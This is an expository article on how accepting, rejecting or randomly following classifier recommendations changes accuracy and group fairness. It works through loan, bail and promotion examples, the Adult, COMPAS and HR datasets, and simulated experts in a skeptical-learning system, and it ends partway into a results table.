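# Accepting, Rejecting or Randomising Algorithmic Suggestions: Effects on Accuracy and Group Fairness in Classification

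## The decision, the possible responses and the measures

In algorithmic decision support, a statistical model gives advice and a person decides. Banks use it for loans, courts for bail and sentencing, and employers for recruitment. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes using rules fitted to past cases. In high-stakes settings a classifier seldom works alone, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) point out in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, because the law is often an obstacle to full automation and many people expect experts to know things that the model does not. Much research on algorithmic fairness is nevertheless about whether a classifier treats groups equally when it does work alone. When a person decides, the accuracy and fairness of the final decisions depend on which recommendations that person follows, and for whom.

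A loan officer reads an application and would refuse it because the applicant has changed jobs twice in two years. A model that uses income, debts and repayment history recommends approval. The officer reconsiders and approves the loan, and two years later the applicant has repaid it in full. The case has four parts: the officer's own judgement (refuse), the recommendation (approve), the final decision (approve) and the outcome (repaid). A recommendation, or suggestion, is the label that a model proposes for one case. "Expert alone" refers to the decisions a person would make without any recommendation. If the officer had still refused the loan, that would have been an override, which is a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

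Researchers seldom observe all four parts. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed participants loan profiles with a model's prediction of whether each loan would be repaid on time, then asked for their own prediction, so the study did not record what participants would have predicted unaided. Outcomes can also be missing, since a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, describe the same difficulty with defendants, whose later offences can be observed only if the court releases them. They also warn against inferring the quality of assisted decisions from the quality of the model, because a model may outperform judges on its own and still change little if the judges disregard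 it.

### Accepting, rejecting and randomising

A response pattern is the rule, stated or not, by which a person accepts or rejects recommendations across cases. It affects the final decisions only where the person and the model disagree. Suppose the officer and the model agree on 70 of 100 applications and differ on 30. If the officer always accepts, the final decisions are the model's. If the officer always rejects, there are 30 overrides, and the final decisions are those the officer would have made alone. Rejecting here means keeping one's own label, not doing the opposite of what the model recommends, which would also reverse the 70 shared judgements.

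Random acceptance settles each disagreement between the officer and the model by chance. With even odds, about 15 of the 30 disagreements go to the officer and 15 to the model. "Randomise" can also mean making a coin-flip decision, which draws the label itself by chance and ignores both the case and the recommendation. This is much more drastic because it can produce a label that neither the officer nor the model gave, which random acceptance never does. On the same 100 applications, a fair coin would do so in about 35 of the 70 cases where the two agree.

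*A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes responding to suggestions at random from labelling at random. Its simulated users accept suggestions, decline them or choose between the two at random, while a separate "Coin-Tosser" labels records by coin flip. Frank trains a model on the user's labels while the user is still working through the records. In skeptical learning, which is a set-up of this kind, the model also flags doubtful labels, so the user makes a judgement before it is challenged.

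Decision-makers in real institutions tend to comply selectively, which means they follow recommendations more often for some people or groups than for others. Ge and colleagues write selective compliance as a function c(x, a), where x is the features of a case, such as education or past defaults, and a is a protected attribute such as gender. When c is 1, the decision-maker adopts the model's decision, and when c is 0, the decision-maker's own policy applies. Always accepting sets c to 1 for every case, and always rejecting sets it to 0. Under random acceptance, chance determines c, and their results also cover this case.

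The function can affect groups unequally even if group membership is not one of its inputs. An officer who trusts the model only for applicants with long credit histories will follow it less often for any group whose histories tend to be short. Ge and colleagues also cite evidence that compliance can differ by race among otherwise similar people. In a study of bond decisions in Kentucky, judges overrode a risk tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

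### Accuracy, selection rates and error rates

Comparing final decisions with outcomes measures the effect of a response pattern. The table makes this comparison for two invented groups of 100 loan applicants, assuming that everyone's outcome is known. The positive label is "will repay", and the corresponding decision is approval. The last column shows group B after the bank has approved 12 more applicants from that group.

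| | Group A | Group B | Group B, 12 more approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 48 | 32 | 36 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives) | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Refused, would default (true negatives) | 32 | 48 | 40 |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% | 56% |
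| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 33% |

The base rate is the share of cases whose recorded label is positive, here 60 in 100 for group A. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the outcome, which is 48 plus 32, or 80 in 100. The selection rate is the share of applicants who receive the favourable label, whether or not they would repay, which is 48 plus 8, or 56 in 100. The false-negative rate is the 12 wrongly refused applicants divided by the 60 who would repay, and the false-positive rate is the 8 wrongly approved divided by the 40 who would default. The true-positive rate is one minus the false-negative rate, or 80%.

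The first two columns show a selection-rate gap of 12 percentage points and error-rate gaps of zero. The decisions therefore violate demographic parity (also called statistical parity), which requires a selection-rate gap of zero, but satisfy equalised odds. They also satisfy equal opportunity, a weaker condition that requires only equal true-positive rates.

Suppose the bank now closes the selection-rate gap by approving 12 more applicants in group B, of whom 4 would repay and 8 would default. Both groups then have a selection rate of 56%, but their false-negative rates differ by 10 percentage points and their false-positive rates by 13, and accuracy in group B has fallen to 76%. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the two absolute differences to get a single score for the violation of equalised odds, from 0 to 2. Here the score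 is 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.23. It does not show which group benefits. In this example, creditworthy applicants in group B are now less likely to be wrongly refused than those in group A.

The conflict follows from a short identity. In any group,

selection rate = true-positive rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate).

If both groups have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, the gap between their selection rates equals the difference between those two rates multiplied by the difference between the groups' base rates: (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.12. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate. In the second case, people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would default. A coin flip with the same odds for everyone has this property, so it satisfies demographic parity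 and equalised odds in expectation but is useless for deciding who should get a loan.

A third standard, predictive parity, requires positive predictions to come true equally often in each group. Of the approved applicants, 48 of 56 in group A would repay (86%), compared with 32 of 44 in group B (73%), so the standard is not met even though the groups' error rates are identical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that predictive parity and equalised odds cannot both hold when base rates differ, except in highly unusual circumstances.

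Accuracy can also be misleading when one outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put it, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time, even though it identifies no reoffenders.

### Three benchmark datasets

Simulations need fully labelled records, which researchers mostly take from public benchmark datasets. The three relevant here are Adult, COMPAS and HR. In the samples that *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* uses, about 25% of the labels are positive in Adult, 50% in COMPAS and 8% in HR. The groups are men and women, and the gap is the men's positive rate minus the women's.

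Adult contains 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, about two thirds of them men. The positive label is an annual income above $50,000. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues found that this threshold was at the 76th percentile of individual income that year, but at the 89th among women. The large majority of women in the data are therefore negatives. This base rate explains why a plain logistic regression classifies 92.7% of women correctly, compared with 85% of people overall, and the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model serves women well. When Ding and colleagues varied the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, accuracy and the fairness gaps changed substantially, so a gap measured on Adult depends partly on the choice of $50,000. Giving everyone the same label is already 75.4% accurate on the test data used in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*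 (2021).

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial risk score used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica published the data in 2016, with records of defendants from Broward County, Florida. Le Quy and colleagues count 7,214 defendants, or 6,172 after the usual clean-up, of whom 81% are men and about 45% have the positive label, which means rearrest within two years. Most studies compare Black and white defendants, though some compare men and women. Unlike in Adult, the positive label is unfavourable, so a higher positive rate for men is a disadvantage to them unless the researcher has recoded the label so that "positive" means no rearrest.

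The COMPAS label also has a processing error. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. The dataset therefore includes too many recidivists, which makes its recidivism base rate too high.

HR consists of promotion records. Their fields match those of Kaggle's *HR Analytics*, a public dataset about employees of a large multinational company, with gender, age, training scores, last year's rating and any awards won. The positive label is "recommended for promotion". Narayanan (2025) reports in *Designing for Ethical AI* that the promotion dataset has more than 54,000 rows, with 8.5% promoted. At that base rate, promoting nobody would be over 91% accurate and would give a selection-rate gap of zero.

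### What the recorded label records

In all three datasets, accuracy means agreement with the recorded labels, so its value depends on what was recorded. The HR label is a past decision by the company, so a model that reproduces it perfectly also reproduces any favouritism among the managers. Income in Adult is closer to a plain fact, but it reflects the labour market of the early 1990s, including any unequal pay and unequal access to jobs at the time.

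Courts want to know about reoffending, but the COMPAS data record rearrests. Suppose that 40 of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, and that the police catch 30 of the 40 in one group and 20 of the 40 in the other, with no mistaken arrests. Judged against the arrest record, a forecaster who names exactly the people who reoffend would have an accuracy of 90% and a false-positive rate of 14% in the first group, and 80% and 25% in the second. A perfect forecaster thus appears inaccurate and biased against the group whose offenders more often escape arrest. A model that matched the arrest record exactly would score 100% in both groups while missing a quarter of the reoffenders in the first and half in the second. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) makes the general point that a model can look fair on rearrest and be unfair as a predictor of reoffending.

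There is also no simple way to correct for the use of arrests as a proxy for offences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where the police actively look for offenders. Their own analysis covers violent crimes in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Within states, arrest rates for murder and forcible rape were similar for Black and white offenders. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because jurisdictions with larger shares of Black offenders made fewer arrests per offence. The direction of the error therefore varies with the offence and the place, and a researcher who has only the COMPAS data cannot determine it. For this reason, *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) presents its COMPAS results only as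 a technical comparison with earlier work.

A manager may override a model's advice to promote a woman the company had unfairly passed over. That decision counts as a false positive when scored against the HR record, so it lowers the manager's accuracy.

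## How each response changes accuracy and group gaps

If a model gives an applicant the same label no matter who reads the label or what that person decided earlier, the final decisions depend only on the expert's own labels, the model's labels and the response pattern. For most patterns, simple arithmetic then gives the effect on accuracy and on the gaps between groups.

### Random acceptance

Write 1 for a favourable label and 0 for an unfavourable one. Let e be the label the expert would give an applicant alone, m the model's label, and q the share of disagreements that chance awards to the model. The applicant's final label is then, on average,

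(1 − q) × e + q × m.

Where expert and model agree, this is the label they share. The average over a whole group is the group's selection rate:

final selection rate = (1 − q) × expert's selection rate + q × model's selection rate.

The true-positive and false-positive rates mix in the same way, because they are the average labels among people who would repay and people who would default, respectively. Accuracy does too, since the final decision is right with probability 1 − q when only the expert is right and q when only the model is.

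Suppose the loan officer agrees with the model on 70 of 100 applications, and 60 of those 70 shared decisions are right. Suppose also that the model is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The officer must be right in the other 10, because with only two labels, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The officer alone is 70% accurate, the model is 80% accurate, and random acceptance with q = 0.5 has an expected accuracy of 75%. On a single batch of 100 applications, chance would often move that last result two or three points either way.

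If q is the same for both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

final gap = (1 − q) × expert's gap + q × model's gap.

The final gap therefore always lies between the two original ones. Suppose the officer's selection rate is 12 points higher for men and the model's is 6 points higher for women, so the gaps are +12 and −6. Choosing between their decisions with equal probability gives a gap of +3. Using the model's decision with probability q = 2/3 brings the gap to zero. Men and women are then selected at the same overall rate, but a man whose case goes to the officer still benefits from the officer's preference.

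The same mixture also describes people who take a weighted average of their own estimate and the model's. Ge and colleagues point out that earlier research found this to be common.

Predictive parity is an exception to the rule because it compares the share of approved applicants who repay, and random acceptance changes the denominator of that share by different amounts in different groups. Suppose that 80% of the officer's approvals and 60% of the model's would repay in both groups, so neither source has a gap. In group A the officer approves 50 people and the model 10, while in group B the officer approves 10 and the model 50. If each source is followed with even odds, about 77% of approved applicants in group A would repay (23 of 30), compared with 63% in group B (19 of 30).

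### Coin-flip decisions

A coin-flip decision ignores both parties. Suppose a fair coin replaces the recommendation in a share r of cases, picked at random, and the person follows the model in the rest. Half the flips are favourable in every group, and half match the outcome whatever the outcome is, so

final selection rate = (1 − r) × model's selection rate + r × 50%,

final accuracy = (1 − r) × model's accuracy + r × 50%.

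The term r × 50% is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one selection rate is subtracted from the other, and the gap is multiplied by 1 − r. At r = 0.5, a model with 80% accuracy and a 20-point gap drops to 65% accuracy and a 10-point gap. Gaps in error rates shrink by the same factor, but the error rates themselves get worse. For example, a true-positive rate of 80% falls to 65%, and a false-positive rate of 20% rises to 35%.

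Randomly accepting the model's suggestions does not always narrow the gap between groups. If the expert and the model both favour men by 20 points, the gap stays at 20 whatever the acceptance probability q, while replacing half of the decisions with coin flips (r = 0.5) would halve it.

Fair coins also change how many people get the favourable label. In promotion records such as HR, about 8% of labels are positive. If a model recommends 8% of employees for promotion, using a fair coin at r = 0.5 would raise the share promoted to 29%. A coin that comes up favourable 8% of the time keeps the share at 8% and shrinks the gap just as much, but only 8% of the people promoted by the coin were recommended for promotion in the records.

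Replacing a share r of recommendations with fair coin flips reverses a random share r/2 of them on average, because half the flips match the original recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of random overriding in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If a model is 70% accurate and a person follows 70% of its recommendations without being able to tell good ones from bad, the expected accuracy is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. Random overriding lowers the expected accuracy of any model that does better than chance, so it is a useful baseline for evaluating the overrides of real decision-makers such as bail judges.

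### Acceptance that depends on the group or the advice

When acceptance differs by group, the final gap is no longer guaranteed to lie between the expert's and the model's. Suppose an expert selects 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, a gap of 10 points, while the model selects 60% of both and has no gap. If the expert follows the model only for group 1, the selection rates become 60% and 40%, and the gap doubles to 20 points. Ge and colleagues use a similar example, with true-positive rates instead of selection rates, to motivate their theorem on recommendations that are safe under any pattern of compliance.

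A less extreme difference can also widen the gap. Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of disagreements that go to the model in the two groups, again at random. The selection rates are then 50 + 10q₁ and 40 + 20q₀, and the gap is

10 + 10q₁ − 20q₀.

The gap between groups exceeds the expert's 10 points whenever the acceptance rate in group 1 (q₁) is more than twice the rate in group 0 (q₀). For example, the gap is 12 points when the acceptance rate is 80% in group 1 and 30% in group 0.

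If the model is more accurate than the expert in both groups, following it only for group 1 raises overall accuracy but also doubles the gap between the groups. An institution that monitored only accuracy would see the improvement but not the larger gap.

Acceptance can also depend on what the model recommends. A lenient officer might accept only favourable recommendations, and so approve everyone whom either the officer or the model would approve. A strict officer might accept only unfavourable ones, and so approve only applicants whom both would approve. The effect depends on how much the two sets of approvals overlap. Suppose that, of 100 applicants in group 1, the officer and the model would both approve 35, the officer alone another 15 and the model alone another 25. Of 100 applicants in group 0, both would approve 40 and the model alone another 20. These counts match the selection rates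 above and give the following results.

| Response to the recommendations | Group 1 selected | Group 0 selected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all (expert alone) | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| Accept all | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Settle disagreements at random, q = 0.5 | 55% | 50% | +5 |
| Accept for group 1 only | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| Accept for group 0 only | 50% | 60% | −10 |
| Accept favourable ones only | 75% | 60% | +15 |
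| Accept unfavourable ones only | 35% | 40% | −5 |

The lenient and the strict officer each apply one rule to everybody, but both produce a gap outside the range from 0 to 10. This happens because group 1 has 15 people whom only the expert would approve, and group 0 has none. The lenient officer approves all 15, while the strict officer rejects them all.

Leniency produces at least as many false positives, and at most as many false negatives, as either source alone, while strictness does the reverse. A lenient officer approves everyone the expert would approve, plus the applicants whom only the model would approve. Compared with the model, the officer adds those whom only the expert would approve. The lenient officer is more accurate than both sources if more than half of each added set would repay, and a strict officer, who rejects both sets, is more accurate than both if more than half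 of each would default.

### When the final decisions beat both sources

A person can improve on the model only by overriding it. Overriding a wrong recommendation gains one correct decision and overriding a correct one loses one. It follows from the accounting in Schoeffer and colleagues that

final accuracy − model's accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides,

where both kinds of override are shares of all cases. Overrides must therefore fall on the model's errors more often than on its correct calls. This is a demanding condition, because a good model makes few errors to find.

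*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to improve accuracy by overriding a model's advice. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice that was right for 75% of the listings. They overrode 39% of the wrong recommendations but only 28% of the correct ones, so they had some ability to spot errors. But because correct recommendations were three times as common, overrides of correct advice made up 20.8% of all decisions, compared with 9.7% for overrides of wrong advice. Final accuracy was about 64%, well below the model's 75%.

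A person can beat a model that is 75% accurate only by overriding its errors at more than three times the rate of its correct recommendations. For a 90% accurate model, the rate must be more than nine times as high. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that anyone who overrides more than 20% of a 90% accurate model's recommendations will be less accurate than the model, because at most 10% of cases can be corrections.

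Accuracy can rise even when people get no better at spotting a model's errors. Mishra and colleagues gave one group of participants only the model's overall advice. A second group also saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The second group was more accurate (66.9%, against 61.8%), although it correctly overrode the model slightly less often (in 8.9% of decisions, against 10.9%). It did better mainly because it followed a fairly good model more often.

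In the loan example, the model is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements and the officer's own judgment is right in 10. The final decisions are more accurate than either alone only if the officer settles more than 20 disagreements correctly. Choosing between the two at random with even odds would give about 15 correct decisions.

If the officer always follows whichever party is more confident, the resulting decisions can be less accurate than either the officer's or the model's alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general version of this for parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which a party assigns a 70% chance, 70% turn out positive. Any fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no will in some settings be less accurate than the least accurate party, unless it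 essentially always defers to the same one. Averaging the probabilities or taking a majority vote can therefore also do worse than every party. This happens because a party's probabilities can be calibrated across all its cases but not among the cases where the other party disagrees. For example, an officer's 95% estimates can be right 95% of the time overall but much less often when the model predicts the opposite.

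The theorem's one exception is for a party that is completely certain, so one party can make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues conclude that any more ambitious division of labour needs further structure, such as independent errors or data on who tends to be right in which cases. Their result covers deterministic rules, so it does not apply to random acceptance, whose expected accuracy is never below the worse party's or above the better party's.

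### Which types of case gain

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, treat accuracy and fairness in one model. They divide cases into types and assume that, within a type, the human always has the same average loss h and the algorithm the same average loss a. Loss is any measure of error, such as the share of wrong decisions. For each type, the loss of the human who uses the algorithm is

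combined loss = (1 − w) × a + w × h,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the human's own judgement. Random acceptance is the special case in which w equals 1 − q for every type. The formula assumes that the combined loss always falls between the two separate losses, so it leaves out cases where a recommendation prompts someone to notice what neither party had seen.

In the example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor alone is off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common types, and each pair of numbers in the table lists type 1 first.

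| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on the doctor | Doctor with algorithm | Combined average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.94, 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Better reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Better reliance, more varied errors | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.44, 0.46 | 0.45 |

The doctor's average loss, the algorithm's average loss and the average weight on the doctor (0.5) are the same in every row. The rows differ only in where each party errs and where the doctor relies on the algorithm, but the combined result ranges from worse than both parties to better than both.

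Donahue and colleagues give the exact condition. Let H and A be the average losses of the human and the algorithm, with A no larger than H. The combination beats both if and only if

(H − A) × average w < covariance of w with (a − h).

The left side is the increase in loss from giving any weight to the party that is worse on average. The right side is the reduction in loss from giving that weight to the types where the algorithm does relatively badly. In the last row of the table, the increase is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the reduction is 0.175, so the overall loss is 0.05 lower than the algorithm's loss of 0.5. In the middle row, the reduction is only 0.1, so the doctor would do better to follow the algorithm every time. Random acceptance can never beat the better source because it uses a constant weight, which has zero covariance with any variable.

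The same model implies a problem for fairness. If the combination beats both the human and the algorithm, at least one type of case does no better than under the human alone. In the last row, the loss for type 1 falls from 1.15 to 0.44, while the loss for type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. This is because every type could gain only if the algorithm were better than the human on every type, and then no mixture could beat the algorithm alone.

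The effect on demographic groups depends on how the types are spread among them. If all type 1 patients were men and all type 2 patients were women, women would be worse off than before the hospital bought the algorithm. If each sex were split evenly between the two types, the average loss would fall from 0.75 to 0.45 for both sexes.

Combining the human and the algorithm can leave one type of record worse off and still narrow the gap in loss between types. The difference in loss between the two types of record is 0.8 for the doctor alone, 0.6 for the algorithm and 0.02 for the combination. The gap can also widen when average loss falls. Donahue and colleagues construct an example with three types in which the average loss is 0.68 for the human, 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.40 for the combination, but the difference between the best-served and worst-served types grows slightly, from 0.80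 and 0.83 for the two separately to 0.84 combined. They show that the combined difference cannot exceed the larger of the two separate differences if neither party is better than the other on both of those extreme types, a condition their example doesn't meet because the algorithm is better on both.

Equal losses are a weaker standard than equalised odds. Two groups can have the same share of wrong decisions even if one group's errors are mostly wrongful refusals and the other's are mostly wrongful approvals.

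### Randomising on purpose to equalise error rates

All the patterns so far leave gaps in error rates between groups as a by-product. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity as criteria for classifiers, showed how to remove such gaps by randomising decisions to a different degree for each group.

Suppose a lender's model has false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% each for men and 20% each for women. The lender can't lower the women's error rates to the men's by changing the recommendations alone, since that would take better information, but it can raise the men's. If it replaces a randomly chosen quarter of the recommendations for men with fair coin flips, each of their error rates becomes 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. The decisions then satisfy equalised odds, but with equal numbers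 of men and women, overall accuracy falls from 85% to 80%.

Hardt and colleagues prove the general case by plotting each group's false-positive rate against its true-positive rate. Approving everyone, refusing everyone, following the classifier and reversing it give each group four points, and random mixtures of the four can produce any point in the area between them. An equalised-odds rule is a point that lies in both groups' areas, and a linear program finds the one with the lowest expected loss.

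When the algorithm gives a score instead of a yes-or-no label, fewer decisions need to be random. The lender can set two thresholds for each group, approve everyone above the higher one, refuse everyone below the lower one and decide at random only for applicants in between. Equal opportunity needs no randomisation, because one well-chosen threshold per group can equalise the true-positive rates.

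Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would keep under different fairness rules, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed the lender makes money only on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Using one threshold for all four racial and ethnic groups kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds lowers profit because the lender must classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group for which the score is least informative.

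The obvious objection to randomising is that it treats like cases differently. Two men with identical applications can get different answers, and the lender discards information it already had. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) also argues that no group has a reason to prefer the randomised classifier. In the example above, women's decisions are unchanged and men's are worse. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) raises a similar objection to its own algorithm, which equalises a measure of error by withholding predictions from randomly chosen people. It calls the method "fundamentally unsatisfactory" and expects most practitioners to object to random decisions in health care or criminal justice.

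Hardt and colleagues defend the correction because it gives lenders an incentive to improve their models. A lender that loses money because its model predicts poorly for women has a reason to collect better data about them, and as the model improves, less randomisation is needed. This answers the objection that nobody could benefit, but only if the lender does invest in better data. Until then, the correction also harms creditworthy men, because the lender wrongly refuses 20% of them instead of 10%. The version with two thresholds is easier to defend than coin flips for a random quarter of men, because it randomises decisions only for applicants with middling scores.

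The correction has lasted as a technique. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared it with later methods across 11 prediction tasks and more than 11,000 trained models. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model afterwards could achieve the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) still uses randomised adjustment to equalise error rates, as a benchmark for studying the remaining conflict with predictive parity.

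A person who accepts recommendations at different rates for different groups is also randomising by group, but with less control. In the example with selection rates of 50% and 40%, rejecting every recommendation for group 1 and accepting a random half of those for group 0 where the person and the model disagree would bring both rates to 50%. But the person can choose only one acceptance rate per group, which is generally not enough to equalise both true-positive and false-positive rates unless the person's and the model's error rates happen to allow it.

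Hardt and colleagues' correction also applies to the recommendations, before anyone has responded to them. An officer's own false-negative rates might differ by 10 points between two groups, while the corrected model's rates are equal. If the officer follows the model in a random half of disagreements in each group, a gap of 5 points remains. If the officer follows the model more often for one group, the gap can be larger than the original 10 points.

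## Simulated experts on three benchmark datasets

The calculations so far treat the model's labels as given, but many systems keep learning from the decisions they have advised on. A person who gives in to a bad recommendation then makes a wrong decision and also trains the model on a wrong example. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia simulated this process in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, posted in March 2025.

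The researchers' program, Frank, helps a person label records one at a time. For the experiments, they replaced the person with simulated experts and fixed in advance each expert's skill and how it responded to suggestions. The records came from the Adult, COMPAS and HR datasets. Frank can also run fairness checks, but the results in this section come from ordinary skeptical learning, which doesn't include them.

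### How skeptical learning works

Skeptical learning comes from research on phone assistants. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes*, give the example of an assistant that reminds someone to take insulin, and so must infer the user's location and activity from sensor readings. It learns to do this from labels the user supplies, but users are often inattentive. The usual remedies are to discard odd-looking labels or use a model that tolerates some errors. Skeptical learning instead asks the user to reconsider odd-looking labels, which may recover the correct ones.

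Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024), in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, set out the procedure that Frank also follows. For a yes-or-no label it has five steps:

1. The person labels a record.
2. The model predicts a label for the same record, independently of the person.
3. If the two labels differ, the program calculates a doubt score. If the score is above a threshold, the program shows the person the model's label and asks whether to adopt it. Otherwise the person's label stands.
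4. The person accepts or refuses the suggestion, which settles the final label.
5. The model updates itself on the record and its final label, and the next record arrives.

The person always decides the final label. The program has no access to the recorded labels, so it treats the final label as the truth when it retrains the model and when it works out how reliable the model and the person have been.

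Accepting every suggestion also applies to a smaller share of decisions here than it did for the loan officer, who saw a recommendation for every application. Frank keeps the person's label whenever the model agrees with it or the doubt score is too low.

### The doubt score

The score compares two products. The first is the model's confidence in its own label, multiplied by the model's track record with that label. The second is the model's confidence in the person's label, multiplied by the person's track record with that one. In symbols,

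doubt = c(m) × T_model(m) − c(e) × T_person(e),

where m is the model's label and e is the person's. The probabilities that the model assigns to the two labels are c(m) and c(e), which add up to 1. T_model(m) is the share of the model's past predictions of m that became the final label, and T_person(e) is the same share for the person and label e.

Suppose a person labels someone in the Adult data as earning over $50,000, and the model gives this a probability of 30%. The model has predicted "no" 20 times, and 18 of those predictions became final. The person has answered "yes" 10 times, and 6 of those answers became final. The doubt score is 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.45, which is above a threshold of 0.4, so the program would question the label.

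The person's response changes the next score, even before retraining changes the model's probabilities. If the person gives in, the model's record for "no" rises to 19 out of 21 and the person's record for "yes" falls to 6 out of 11. An identical case would then score 0.47, compared with 0.41 if the person refuses. Neither change depends on who was right. Someone who is always right but always gives in will therefore build up a poor record, and the program will prompt that person to reconsider labels more often.

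The formula that Mazzoni and colleagues print divides by the number of all past records, but their description implies dividing by the number of times the label came up. If the program follows the printed formula, rare labels always have a poor record. About 8% of the labels in HR are positive, so a manager who was right about every employee would have a record of 0.08 for "promote" and 0.92 for "don't promote". The program would then question promotions much more readily than refusals.

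The score also depends on how well the model's probabilities reflect what it has learned. The original version of skeptical learning used random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on a label. These tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar cases, and according to Bontempelli and colleagues, an overconfident model may keep challenging people however reliable they have been. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) points out that early in a run, the model has seen few records and is often too uncertain to challenge even a wrong label. Mazzoni and colleagues later proposed giving older records less weight in the track records, so that the model's early mistakes gradually stop counting against it.

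### Five experts and three responses

One of Frank's simulated experts always gives the recorded label, another gives it 75% of the time, and the Coin-Tosser picks a label by coin flip. The other two are standard statistical methods. Naive Bayes estimates how strongly each feature indicates each label and combines the estimates as if the features were unrelated. Nearest neighbours gives a record the label most common among the records most similar to it.

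An expert that errs at random on 25% of records is equivalent to a perfect expert with half of its decisions replaced by fair coin flips. Its selection-rate gap should therefore be half the gap in the records, and the Coin-Tosser's should be zero on average. Naive Bayes and nearest neighbours are more like human decision-makers in that their errors depend on the features of a case and can fall more heavily on one sex.

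Each expert accepted all of Frank's suggestions, rejected all of them or chose at random. The researchers used 2,000 records per dataset and repeated the experiments 10 times. At the samples' base rates, this gives about 500 positive labels in Adult and 1,000 in COMPAS, but only 160 in HR.

Earlier simulations of skeptical learning assumed that annotators respond to challenges more helpfully than Frank's simulated experts do. In the first ones, a challenged annotator always replied with the correct label. Bontempelli and colleagues gave their annotator a 10% or 40% chance of answering wrongly, but assumed that a challenge never turned a correct label into a wrong one. Frank's experts accept or reject suggestions regardless of whether they or the algorithm is right, so the simulation can also show challenges causing harm.

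Real people are more selective than any of the three fixed responses. *Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso et al., 2025) tested skeptical learning for four weeks with students at the University of Trento. A phone app asked the students every half hour where they were, and in the second and third weeks it questioned suspicious answers each evening. On most days, students left more than half of these challenges unanswered. When they replied, they chose the model's label 25% of the time, confirmed their own first answer about 60% of the time and named a third location 15% of the time.

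On average, a version of the model that never challenged the students predicted their locations just as well. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that the students' answers were mostly consistent because the study was short and asked about only one thing, though they also think some students may have rejected the model's labels out of frustration. People usually know where they were that afternoon, but a loan officer does not know who will repay, so the 25% acceptance rate is a poor guide to recruitment or lending.

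### Results for an expert who is always right

If the simulated expert is always right, every error in the final labels comes from a suggestion the expert accepted. The table gives the accuracy of the final labels, the selection-rate gap (men's rate minus women's) and the model's own accuracy.

| Response | Adult: final accuracy | Adult: gap | Adult: model's accuracy | COMPAS: final accuracy | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: model's accuracy |
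|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
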